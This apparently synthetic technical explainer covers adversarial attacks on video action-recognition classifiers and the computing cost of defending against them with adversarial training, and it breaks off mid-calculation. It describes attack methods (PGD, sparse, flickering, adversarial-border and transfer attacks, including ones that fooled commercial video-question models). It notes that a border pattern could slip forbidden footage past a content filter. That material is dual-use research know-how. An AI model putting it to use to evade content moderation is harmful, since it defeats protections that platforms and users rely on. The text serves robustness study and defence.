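# Adversarial training for video action recognition: computing cost, clean accuracy and robustness

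## Video classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Action recognition is the task of naming the action in a short video, such as playing the violin or pushing a cup across a table. A video classifier does this by assigning a block of frames one label from a fixed list. An attacker can compute pixel changes that a viewer would hardly notice but that make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains the classifier on inputs altered by an attack algorithm and paired with the correct labels. Researchers developed the method on still images, and the literature on video remains small.

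### Clips and the networks that label them

The input to a video classifier is a clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). The clip is an array $X \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times H \times W \times C}$, and its label y is one of K action classes. One colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames holds about 4.8 million. Since a clip covers only part of a video, test software usually averages the scores from several clips of each video.

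A 3D CNN processes the clip with small filters that slide across height, width and time. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter computes a weighted sum over 3 × 3 pixels in three neighbouring frames, so it can respond to moving edges as well as still ones. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so each of their outputs depends on a larger part of the clip. The network then averages the last of these outputs over space and time, and a final layer converts the averages into K scores. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Some designs start from filters already trained on images and extend them along the time axis, while others reduce computation by splitting each 3D filter into a spatial part and a temporal part.

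A video Transformer cuts the frames into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then apply attention, which replaces each patch's numbers with a weighted sum over the other patches, using weights the network computes for each pair. Two patches at opposite ends of the clip can therefore influence each other within a single layer, whereas in a 3D CNN this takes many layers. Attention over all pairs requires a lot of computation. Eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels, in patches of 16 × 16, make 1,568 patches and almost 2.5 million pairs. TimeSformer reduces the computation by applying attention over time and space in separate steps, and Video Swin does so by restricting attention to local windows.

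The two families reach similar accuracy on ordinary video. *VidConv* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) compiles results on the Kinetics-400 dataset, where the best 3D CNN classifies 79.1% of videos correctly and the largest Video Swin model 80.6%. The Swin model needs 282 billion arithmetic operations per clip, compared with 48 billion for the 3D CNN.

### The datasets, and which of them need the order of frames

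Much of the work on adversarial training for video uses UCF-101, a dataset of user-uploaded footage with moving cameras and cluttered backgrounds (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012, *UCF101*). It has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, about 27 hours in all. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) uses a split with 9,537 training videos and 3,783 test videos, which leaves fewer than a hundred training videos per class on average. The videos in each class are also less varied than their number suggests, because they fall into 25 groups that share features such as the person, the background or the viewpoint (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016). HMDB-51 is smaller, with about 7,000 videos in 51 classes.

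Large networks cannot learn well from so little data, so Kinfu and Vidal first train their network on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos in 700 classes, and then fine-tune it (continue the training) on UCF-101. Kinetics-400, the version most often used for testing, has about 240,000 training and 20,000 validation videos, each a ten-second piece of a YouTube upload. Something-Something v2 is of similar size, with 220,847 videos in 174 classes, but its makers asked crowd workers to film themselves carrying out short instructions with everyday objects.

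The difference matters because many actions are recognisable from a single frame, as when a swimming pool suggests swimming. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) count UCF-101 and Kinetics among the datasets where still appearance and short-term motion carry most of the information, whereas Something-Something has classes such as "Pretending to open something without actually opening it". To test whether frame order matters, they trained two networks under the same conditions on the first version of Something-Something. One averaged the features of the frames, which discards their order, and the other combined them in sequence. With seven frames, the averaging network reached 18.48% accuracy and the sequential one 31.01%.

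Classes within a single dataset also differ in how much recognizing them depends on the order of the frames. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) showed people videos with the frames shuffled and counted a class as temporal if their recognition dropped past a threshold, set at 40% for Kinetics and 60% for Something-Something. An adversarial training result on UCF-101 therefore probably reflects mainly how a network copes with altered appearance, and is weaker evidence of how it copes with altered motion.

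### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines adversarial examples as "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models". For video, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the clip X. It has the same dimensions as the clip, so it can differ from frame to frame. The attack succeeds when $F(X+\delta;\theta) \neq y$, where F is the classifier, θ its weights and y the correct label.

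The attack budget ε limits the size of δ. Without it, the attacker could simply replace the video with another one. Most studies limit the change to each value separately, written as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give the budget in units of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Other attacks alter a few pixels strongly, repaint only the border of the frame, or make the brightness flicker over time.

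In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute how each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can query the classifier many times and use its outputs to construct a perturbation, or compute one on a substitute model and apply it to the target. The second method often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another.

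### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

White-box attacks turn the machinery of training around. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(F(X;\theta), y)\big)$$

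The gradient $g = \nabla_X L$ has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget ε in that direction. It ignores the size because small changes $\delta_j$ to the pixel values raise the loss by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, and if each $\delta_j$ must lie between −ε and ε, this sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ equals ε times the sign of $g_j$.

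That approximation holds only close to the original clip. Over the full distance ε the loss surface bends, and the direction that FGSM computed at the start may be a poor one by the end. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the direction as it goes:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big\{\delta_i + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta), y)\big)\Big\}$$

Each step moves every value of the current perturbation $\delta_i$ by the step size α, then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which cuts any value past the limit ε back to it. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, four steps are just enough to reach the limit. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, extend PGD from images to video by taking the gradient with respect to the whole clip, so every step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network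 for all T frames.

Kinfu and Vidal's undefended 3D CNN correctly classifies 92.3% of the UCF-101 test videos, but only 2.65% after PGD alters them within a perturbation budget of 4/255.

### Clean, robust and corruption accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test videos that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack has altered each video:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(X_n + \delta_n;\theta) = y_n\big]$$

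Here N is the number of test videos, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. A weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget. Image researchers guard against overestimating robustness by reporting results for several attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, reports each model's accuracy on the same 1,000 images without an attack, under 100 steps of PGD, and under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Both PGD and AutoAttack use a budget of 4/255.

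Corruption robustness is how well a model handles damage that wasn't designed to fool it, such as sensor noise, blur, heavy compression or frames lost in transmission. Researchers measure it as accuracy on damaged videos, usually averaged over several kinds and strengths of damage. It therefore describes average performance, whereas robust accuracy is meant to measure performance in the worst case.

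The gap between worst-case and random perturbations is very large in high dimensions. Under the approximation behind FGSM, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, because every value moves in the harmful direction. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel. The average change in the loss is then zero, and its typical size is only $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. For a clip of n values whose gradient entries are all equally large, the worst case exceeds the typical random case by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 2,200 for 4.8 million values. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the factor, and the approximation breaks down at larger budgets. Still, the calculation helps explain how a network can withstand visible noise but fail under a perturbation too faint to notice.

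### Attacks made from open video models

Newer and larger models still have this weakness. Developers now often take a video foundation model, a large published network trained on a broad collection of videos, and adapt it to their own task. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, asked whether an attacker could fool the adapted model using only the published network. Their attacker does not know the victim's task or training data and sends the adapted model no queries.

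The attack needs no labels. It feeds a clip to the open model, records the model's internal features for each frame, and uses gradient steps to search for a perturbation that moves those features away from their original values. One further loss term compares clean with altered frames across the whole batch, and another reduces the similarity between neighbouring altered frames. Without the comparison across the batch, the attack is barely stronger than the plain iterative attack it builds on.

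Lu and colleagues tested the perturbations mainly on action detection, where a system must find when an action occurs in a long video as well as name it. They measured mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. With VideoMAE as the open model and a budget of 8/255, the scores of three detectors that use VideoMAE's features unchanged fell from about 50 to below 0.5 on the THUMOS14 dataset. The score of AdaTAD, a detector that fine-tunes VideoMAE itself, fell from 53.17 to 3.05, compared with 14.17 under the strongest earlier attack. Fine-tuning would explain AdaTAD's slightly higher score, because it changes the weights, so the gradients that the attacker computes on the open model no longer exactly match AdaTAD's.

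The perturbations also transfer to models that answer questions about videos. With the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255, they overturned 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers to action recognition questions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. The makers of both commercial models have since replaced them. Plain clip classifiers fare no better against white-box attacks. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks overturn more than 60% of correct predictions for 15 of 19 classifiers.

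### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training clips small. Adversarial training replaces that loss with the loss under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta), y\big)\Big]$$

The innermost term, $L(F(X+\delta;\theta), y)$, is the loss on a perturbed clip. It uses the original clip's label because a faint perturbation does not change the action shown. The maximum over δ is the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this maximum over clips and labels drawn from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights θ. A low value means that no perturbation within the budget causes a large loss, at least on the training clips. The objective does not cover larger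 budgets or other kinds of perturbation.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between two approximate steps. For each batch of clips, PGD produces one perturbation per clip while the weights stay fixed. The training algorithm then updates the weights once on the perturbed clips, as in ordinary training. The update changes the gradients, so earlier perturbations become outdated and PGD has to run again on the next batch. This procedure, called PGD-AT, follows Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained only on perturbed inputs. An earlier version by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed inputs. Lo and Patel describe adversarial training as the most effective defence, particularly against white-box attacks, and note that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

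On still images, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy (ε = 8/255) and 93.6% clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the top model has 62.12% robust accuracy (ε = 4/255) and 78.80% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that gains from larger models and more training data level off near 90% on CIFAR-10.

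## Generating attacks on a video during training

PGD-AT runs PGD on each batch of clips before it updates the weights. The attack often starts from a random perturbation with each entry between −ε and ε. It then repeats the signed step and the projection a fixed number of times.

With ε = 8 and α = 3, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start adds 1, the attack begins at 121. Positive gradients in the first two steps raise the value to 124 and then 127. A third positive step would take it to 130, which is 10 above the original, so the projection cuts it back to 128. In the fourth step the gradient may turn negative, because it depends on all the other values in the clip, which have also changed. The value then drops to 125. A value of 252 has less room to increase because it cannot exceed 255.

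Kinfu and Vidal describe PGD without a random start, and *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a perturbation of zero. A random start helps when the gradient near the clean clip is misleading. It also gives the network a different perturbation each time a clip is repeated in training.

### Choosing the step size

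The result depends heavily on α. Kinfu and Vidal studied this on UCF-101 with their undefended 3D CNN, a 3D ResNeXt-101. They ran PGD with many combinations of step size and number of steps, and plotted the loss that each combination reached. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, only a narrow range of step sizes produced a strong attack. The best value was about 1/255 for the smaller budget and 1.8/255 for the larger. They then repeated the search for budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and found that the best step size follows a straight line:

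$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon + 1)$$

with both quantities in units of 1/255.

The attack fails when the step size α is very small because the perturbation stays far below the budget ε. For example, ten steps of 0.2/255 from zero move a value by at most 2/255, a quarter of a budget of 8/255. The attack also fails when α is very large. Once α reaches 2ε, a single step is enough to move any value from one limit to the other, so after the projection every entry equals ε times the sign of the latest gradient, regardless of the earlier steps. A larger α produces exactly the same perturbation, which explains why Kinfu and Vidal found the loss flat from 2ε upwards.

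They plotted the loss again after ten epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. The highest loss was much lower, a wider range of step sizes reached it, and the step size that had worked best before still worked. One step size can therefore be used throughout training. The choice probably matters most in the early epochs, while the network still resembles the undefended one.

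Settings copied from image work may not suit video. A common image recipe uses a budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255, which happens to be close to the 1.8/255 that the formula gives. Keeping the same step at another budget is riskier. At a budget of 1/255, the formula gives 0.4/255, and a step of 2/255 falls in the flat region. Some attacks instead divide the budget by the number of steps, which can make the step too small. Hwang and colleagues use 30 steps with a budget of 4/255, so each step is 0.13/255, compared with 1/255 from the formula.

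Their attack nevertheless cut the accuracy of four undefended 3D CNNs on Kinetics-400 to between 0.3% and 8.3%. This is compatible with Kinfu and Vidal's results because they measured the loss, which can keep rising long after the predicted label has changed. A poor step size is therefore easy to miss on an undefended network, but on a defended one it could leave the attack too weak and make the defence look better than it is. Since the formula comes from one network and one dataset, anyone working with another model, especially a Transformer, should search for the best step size again. However, Kinfu and Vidal obtained more robust models with step sizes away from the optimum, so the strongest attack is not necessarily the best one to train on.

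### Perturbations designed for video

Plain PGD changes every value in every frame by a small amount. Researchers have also built attacks that change only some frames, some pixels or the overall colour. To compare them, it helps to have two more measures of size, or norms, besides the largest change to any value (ℓ∞). The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Norm-bounded attacks keep one of these small. Physically realisable attacks may be plainly visible, but they imitate something a person could do in front of the camera, such as putting up a sticker. Lo and Patel sort four attacks in this way, and the same division can be extended to the others:

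| Perturbation | What it changes | What limits it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | Every value in every frame | Change per value (ℓ∞) | Norm-bounded |
| Sparse attack | A few whole frames | Penalty on the ℓ2,1 norm | Norm-bounded |
| Frame saliency | The most sensitive frames, one by one | Change per value (ℓ∞) | Norm-bounded |
| Masked patch | A patch at a random position | Change per value, patch size | Norm-bounded |
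| Salt-and-pepper | Scattered pixels in each frame | Number of pixels (ℓ0) | Norm-bounded |
| Occluding rectangle | A rectangle in each frame | Rectangle size | Physically realisable |
| Adversarial border | A strip around each frame | Strip width | Physically realisable |
| Flickering | One colour offset per frame | Penalties on size and on change over time | Physically realisable |

The sparse attack comes from Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. It has no fixed budget and instead looks for the perturbation that minimises

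$$\lambda \|\delta\|_{2,1} - L(F(X+\delta;\theta), y), \qquad \|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation of frame t and λ sets the balance between a small perturbation and a high loss. The sum over frames is what makes the result sparse. Suppose two frames have perturbations with ℓ2 norms of 3 and 4. The ℓ2 norm of the whole clip is then 5, and it would still be 5 if one frame carried a perturbation of that size and the other none. The ℓ2,1 norm is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the attack gains by concentrating the perturbation in few frames.

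Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, pick the frames directly. They score each frame by its saliency, the average absolute gradient over its pixels:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \big|\nabla_{x_t} L\,[h,w]\big|$$

The attack applies one FGSM step to the frame with the highest score and checks whether the classifier still predicts the correct label. If it does, the attack moves on to the next frame. The stronger version recomputes all the gradients before moving on. Inkawhich and colleagues targeted a classifier whose only input is optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel between neighbouring frames. Because the usual flow algorithms don't readily provide gradients, they estimated the flow with a neural network, FlowNet2.

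At the smallest budget tested, accuracy on stacks of 11 frames fell from 74.0% to 25.3%, or to 3.8% with recomputed gradients. Successful attacks altered only two to three frames on average. The perturbations were much less effective against classifiers that used conventional flow algorithms. The stronger version lowered their accuracy by only about 7 percentage points with one algorithm and 3.5 with the other, although larger budgets lowered it far more.

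The flickering attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) changes the colour of each whole frame by adding the same red, green and blue offset to every pixel. For a 90-frame clip, the attack has only 270 numbers to choose, compared with about 13.5 million for plain PGD at a frame size of 224 × 224. One penalty keeps the offsets small, and another discourages abrupt changes from frame to frame. The attack fooled I3D, a widely used 3D CNN, on every video with offsets averaging about 1% of the full colour range. A single pattern meant to work on all videos needed much larger offsets, averaging 15.5% (about 40/255), and succeeded on 93% of them.

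The average size of a flicker is a poor guide to how visible it is. On a video of someone juggling, Pony and colleagues compared two patterns that both fooled I3D. The smoother one had average offsets of 7.45% but was less noticeable than the rougher one, at 2.97%. They also showed that the attack is physically realisable by performing it in a real room with a coloured LED bulb.

Other attacks confine the perturbation to part of the frame. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) leave the video unchanged and add a thin border around it. The same border works on every frame and every video, so an uploader could compute it once and use it to get forbidden footage past a filter. On a 3D ResNeXt-101 classifying 16-frame, 112×112-pixel clips from UCF-101, a one-pixel border reduced accuracy from 85.95% to 65.77%, and a four-pixel border reduced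 it to 2.05%. A four-pixel border of random noise left accuracy at 79.74%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the optimised pattern, not the border itself.

Lo and Patel compute a separate border for each video, which avoids the computation needed to find a universal one and makes the attack stronger. They also adapt an image attack that runs PGD inside a rectangle. The original version searches for the position that raises the loss most, but they save time by placing the rectangle at random in each frame. A real sticker would stay on its object, so this version only roughly imitates a physical attack. Their salt-and-pepper attack applies PGD to a set number of randomly chosen pixels per frame. Kinfu and Vidal's masked patch covers a fraction r of the frame, with each side scaled by √r, so a patch with r = 0.25 is half as high and half as wide as the frame. The patch is faint local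 noise under a small perturbation budget but would look much like an occluding rectangle under a very large one.

Kinfu and Vidal also compared several of these attacks on 100 UCF-101 videos, averaging over three settings of each attack. Their undefended network had 93% accuracy on clean videos. It classified no videos correctly under the frame saliency and border attacks, 7% under masked patches and 42.3% under flickering. Flickering was much less effective here than in the work of Pony and colleagues, who report complete success on single videos. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and the flickering attack has no common budget, so its strength depends on how heavily the penalties are weighted.

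Some perturbations fit neither group. A slight rotation of a picture changes almost every pixel value, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is large even though a viewer may hardly notice it. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) combines small shifts in pixel position with added noise, and measures the change with a structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure.

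Black-box attacks have also become more selective, because estimating a gradient for a whole clip takes many queries. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) presents AstFocus, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to choose both the frames and the regions within them. The attack in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) refines the choice of region in two stages and then removes unnecessary noise. In the 2025 paper's comparison on UCF-101 with TSM, a video CNN, AstFocus fooled the network on 96% of videos with 1,138 queries on average, while the fastest version of the newer attack fooled it on 94% with 306. Even a few hundred queries per clip would be too many for adversarial training, where the attack has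 to run on every batch and the gradients are available anyway.

### How perturbations depend on time

A perturbation in one frame can affect how a network classifies later ones. Wei and colleagues showed this on a network that encodes each frame with a CNN and passes the results, in order, to a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames. On 40-frame videos from UCF-101, perturbing only the first eight frames fooled the network every time, perturbing four fooled it on 91.8% of videos, and perturbing one fooled it on 59.7%. Fewer frames required a stronger perturbation, with a mean size almost 28 times as large for one frame as for all 40. The effect also fades, and in one example the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

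Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports memory as the explanation. They perturbed only the first 20 frames and also tested a network without memory, which averages the frame features. Perturbations computed on this averaging network fooled it on 87.3% of videos, but fooled two kinds of recurrent network with long memories on 96.8% and 95.2%. Perturbations computed on recurrent networks fooled the averaging network on only 66.7% to 76.8% of videos.

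The evidence for 3D CNNs is mixed. When Mu and colleagues ran the sparse attack on UCF-101, it fooled a recurrent network on 52.8% of videos but I3D on only 10.1%. Hwang and colleagues, however, report that another attack on a single frame reduced accuracy on Kinetics-400 to 0.4% for I3D and to between 1.7% and 9.9% for three other 3D CNNs. That attack exploits structural weaknesses in the network it targets. The datasets and versions of I3D differ, but altering a single frame can be enough to fool a 3D CNN. The sparse attack may simply be poorly suited to such networks. In the flow-based classifiers that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked, every frame except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, so the influence of one frame on its neighbours is built in.

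An attack's effect also depends on the order of the frames. Hwang and colleagues took 1,900 videos that all four of their networks classified correctly, attacked them with a budget of 4/255, and then shuffled the frames within groups of up to 32. Accuracy recovered to more than 50% for three of the four networks, but not for X3D. Shuffling clean videos reduced accuracy comparatively little, so Hwang and colleagues proposed shuffling as a defence.

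They tested two explanations. The first is that the perturbation needs a pattern over time. Making it identical in every frame raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 17.9% on I3D and from 2.3% to 27.5% on SlowFast, another 3D CNN. Shuffling restored much more accuracy, so the pattern can't be the whole explanation.

The second is that each frame's perturbation works only at its own position in the clip. To check this, they repeated one attacked frame throughout the video. I3D then classified 61.1% of videos correctly, close to the 69.1% it reached with a repeated clean frame. For X3D the figures were 45.9% and 67.4%, so the perturbation remained more effective on that model. Repeating a frame also removes the perturbations around it, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of position. But when Hwang and colleagues attacked a clip of identical frames, the perturbations still differed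 greatly from frame to frame, which suggests that position itself matters.

Pony and colleagues reduced this dependence by computing a flickering pattern that works wherever in its cycle the clip begins, because an attacker controlling a lamp cannot know when the classifier will start a new clip. The fooling rate dropped from 93% to 83.1%, even with slightly larger offsets.

Adversarial training needs no such precaution, since the training code controls both the clip and the attack. But the code has to choose and order the frames before it computes the perturbation, because reordering them later could undo much of the attack. Taking the gradient over the whole clip gives a somewhat stronger attack than perturbing each frame separately. When Hwang and colleagues computed the perturbations one frame at a time and then combined them, I3D's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 1.0%, and SlowFast's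 rose from 2.3% to 5.7%.

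## Why adversarial training costs more on video

The compute needed for training is the number of passes through the network multiplied by the compute per pass. Adversarial training increases the number of passes by the same factor on images and video, but each pass takes far more compute on video because a clip contains many frames.

*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) treats run time as the product of the number of gradient computations per training example, the number of examples and the number of epochs. These are enough to compare run times when the network and input size stay the same. Comparing images with video also requires the time each gradient computation takes.

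### The number of passes

Ordinary training runs one forward pass per batch to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. PGD with K steps adds K forward-backward passes before the weight update. Adversarial training therefore needs K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023), so training with a ten-step attack takes 11 times as much computation. The factor can be higher in practice because the network may need more epochs to learn the harder task.

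The increase in computation can also be smaller if the software skips the weight gradients, which PGD doesn't need. The backward pass computes one set of gradients for each layer's outputs and another for its weights, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Without the weight gradients, an attack step takes two units of computation instead of three, so a batch with K attack steps takes 2K + 3 units, compared with 3 in ordinary training. For ten steps, that is 7.7 times as much computation. The estimates below use the simpler factor of 11.

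Adversarial training adds computation only during training, and the finished network classifies videos at its usual speed. Defences that clean each video before classifying it slow down every use of the classifier. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, report that their cleaning step makes classification take 1.7 to 4.4 times as long.

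### The cost of one pass

A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528. A video clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 has 602,112 values, four times as many as the ImageNet image. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 has 32 times as many values as the ImageNet image and 1,568 times as many as the CIFAR-10 image.

The computation in a pass can grow faster than the input. Researchers usually measure it as the number of multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition, in one forward pass. Torchvision, a widely used software library of vision models, lists 1.8 billion multiply-adds for the image network ResNet-18 and 40.7 billion for its 3D version on a 16-frame, 112 × 112 clip. The clip is four times as large as the image but takes 22 times as much computation.

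The difference comes from the number of frames and the size of the filters in each layer. The image network halves the height and width of its 224 × 224 input twice before the first block of filters, down to 56 × 56. The 3D network starts from 112 × 112 and halves them only once, so its first block works on maps of the same height and width, but in 16 frames. Each 3 × 3 × 3 filter also needs three times as much computation at each position as a 3 × 3 filter. The first block therefore needs 16 × 3 = 48 times as much computation as in the image network. Each later block halves the number of frames, so the factors for those blocks are 24, 12 and 6.

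A small design change can greatly alter the count. Another common version of 3D ResNet-18 has larger filters in the first layer, but its count is only about 8 billion because a pooling layer after them halves height, width and time.

The following table compares three image networks with their video counterparts. All the images are 224 × 224.

| Image network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Video network | Clip | Multiply-adds (billions) | Ratio |
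|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 3D ResNet-18 | 16 × 112 × 112 | 40.7 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.6 | TimeSformer | 8 × 224 × 224 | 197 | 11 |
| Swin-B | 15.4 | Video Swin-B | 32 × 224 × 224 | 282 | 18 |

ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are image Transformers, and the video networks beside them in the table extend their designs. The 590 billion multiply-adds reported for TimeSformer cover three crops of a clip, so the table gives a third of that, for one crop. A video network can need much less computation. For example, the 3D CNN in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison uses 48 billion multiply-adds.

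Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to running time. Plinskiy and colleagues timed attacks on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Attacks took an average of 2.26 seconds per video on TimeSformer and 31.55 seconds on Video Swin, although both averaged just over 13 iterations. This 14-fold difference is far larger than one would expect from the counts in the table. The number of clips taken from each video and the efficiency of the software can both affect the time. The test system attacks classifiers that are already trained, so these timings don't directly measure how long training takes.

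### Attention over many patches

In a Transformer, some of the work grows in proportion to the number of patches and some grows with its square. For a standard design with N patches, each represented by d numbers, one layer needs about

$$12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$$

multiply-adds. The first term covers the matrix multiplications that the layer applies to each patch separately. The second covers the comparison of every patch with every other and the weighted sums that follow.

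ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and d = 768. One 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patches, and the formula yields 17.4 billion multiply-adds, close to the published count. The pairwise term accounts for only 4% of them. If the same network instead attends over all the patches of a clip at once, the costs are as follows:

| Input | Patches | Multiply-adds (billions) | Share of pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 196 | 17 | 4% |
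| 8 frames | 1,568 | 179 | 25% |
| 32 frames | 6,272 | 1,258 | 58% |

The number of patches increases 32-fold from the first row to the last, but the computation increases 72-fold. The two terms are equal at N = 6d, which is 4,608 patches, or about 24 frames. Beyond that length, the pairwise comparisons account for most of the computation.

TimeSformer compares each patch only with the 196 patches of its own frame and with the patches at the same position in the other frames. For eight frames, that is 204 comparisons per patch, instead of 1,568 with full attention. But the separate step for time adds its own matrices, so TimeSformer needs slightly more multiply-adds than full attention, 197 billion against 179 billion. On longer clips it needs fewer. By the same arithmetic, a 32-frame clip takes about 780 billion with TimeSformer and 1,258 billion with full attention. Video Swin keeps its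 windows at a fixed size, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches.

### Memory and batch size

The backward pass needs the outputs of every layer, called activations, so the GPU has to keep them in memory after the forward pass. Their total size depends on the clip and the network. PGD runs its steps one after another and can discard the activations of each step before the next begins, so ten steps take more time than one but need about the same memory.

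The convolutional layers of torchvision's 3D ResNet-18 produce about 21.3 million activations for a 16-frame, 112 × 112 clip, which take up 85 MB at four bytes each. The image version produces 2.5 million, or 10 MB. A batch of 60 clips therefore needs at least 5.1 GB of memory, compared with 0.6 GB for 60 images. Doubling the number of frames, the height and the width multiplies the batch's minimum by eight, to 41 GB. That nearly fills a 48 GB card, and actual use is higher because normalisation layers also store activations.

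Full attention can require even more memory. In a model with 12 layers and 12 sets of attention weights per layer, an eight-frame clip produces about 354 million weights, which take up 1.4 GB if the software stores them all. A single image needs 22 MB. Newer attention software recomputes the weights in small pieces instead of storing them, which saves most of this memory but does not reduce the arithmetic.

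The simplest way to stay within the limit is to use a smaller batch. But a GPU does less work per second when it has too few clips to process in parallel. Normalisation layers that use the mean and variance of each batch also get noisier estimates. Spreading the batch over several GPUs helps with the first problem, and with the second if the GPUs share their statistics. Another option is to store only some activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass to each forward-backward pass, or a third more computation. In PGD-AT, the attack steps need this extra computation as well as the update.

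### Decoding the videos

Video files store most frames as changes to other frames, so the software often has to reconstruct several others before it can read one. Image files don't have this dependence. A 32-frame clip that takes every second frame spans 64 frames of the video, and the decoder may have to start well before the first of them.

Decoding can slow ordinary training so much that the GPU waits for data. Adversarial training reduces this waiting because all K + 1 passes use the same decoded clip. Suppose that loading a batch takes two seconds, one pass takes one second, and the next batch loads while the GPU works. Ordinary training then needs two seconds per batch and ten-step PGD-AT needs 11, so adversarial training takes 5.5 times as long instead of 11 times. A slow decoder can therefore lower the measured overhead of adversarial training even though the attack requires just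 as much computation.

### One epoch on Kinetics-400 and on ImageNet

With these quantities, the number of multiply-adds in one epoch is approximately

$$C = 3F\,(K+1)\,M$$

where F is the count for one forward pass and M is the number of training examples. The factor 3 covers one forward pass and a backward pass that costs twice as much. The estimate below assumes ten attack steps, one clip per video in each epoch, about 240,000 training videos for Kinetics-400 and 1.28 million pictures for ImageNet. It ignores decoding and memory limits.

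For Video Swin-B on Kinetics-400, the result is

$$3 \times 282\times10^9 \times 11 \times 240{,}000 \approx 2.2\times10^{18}.$$

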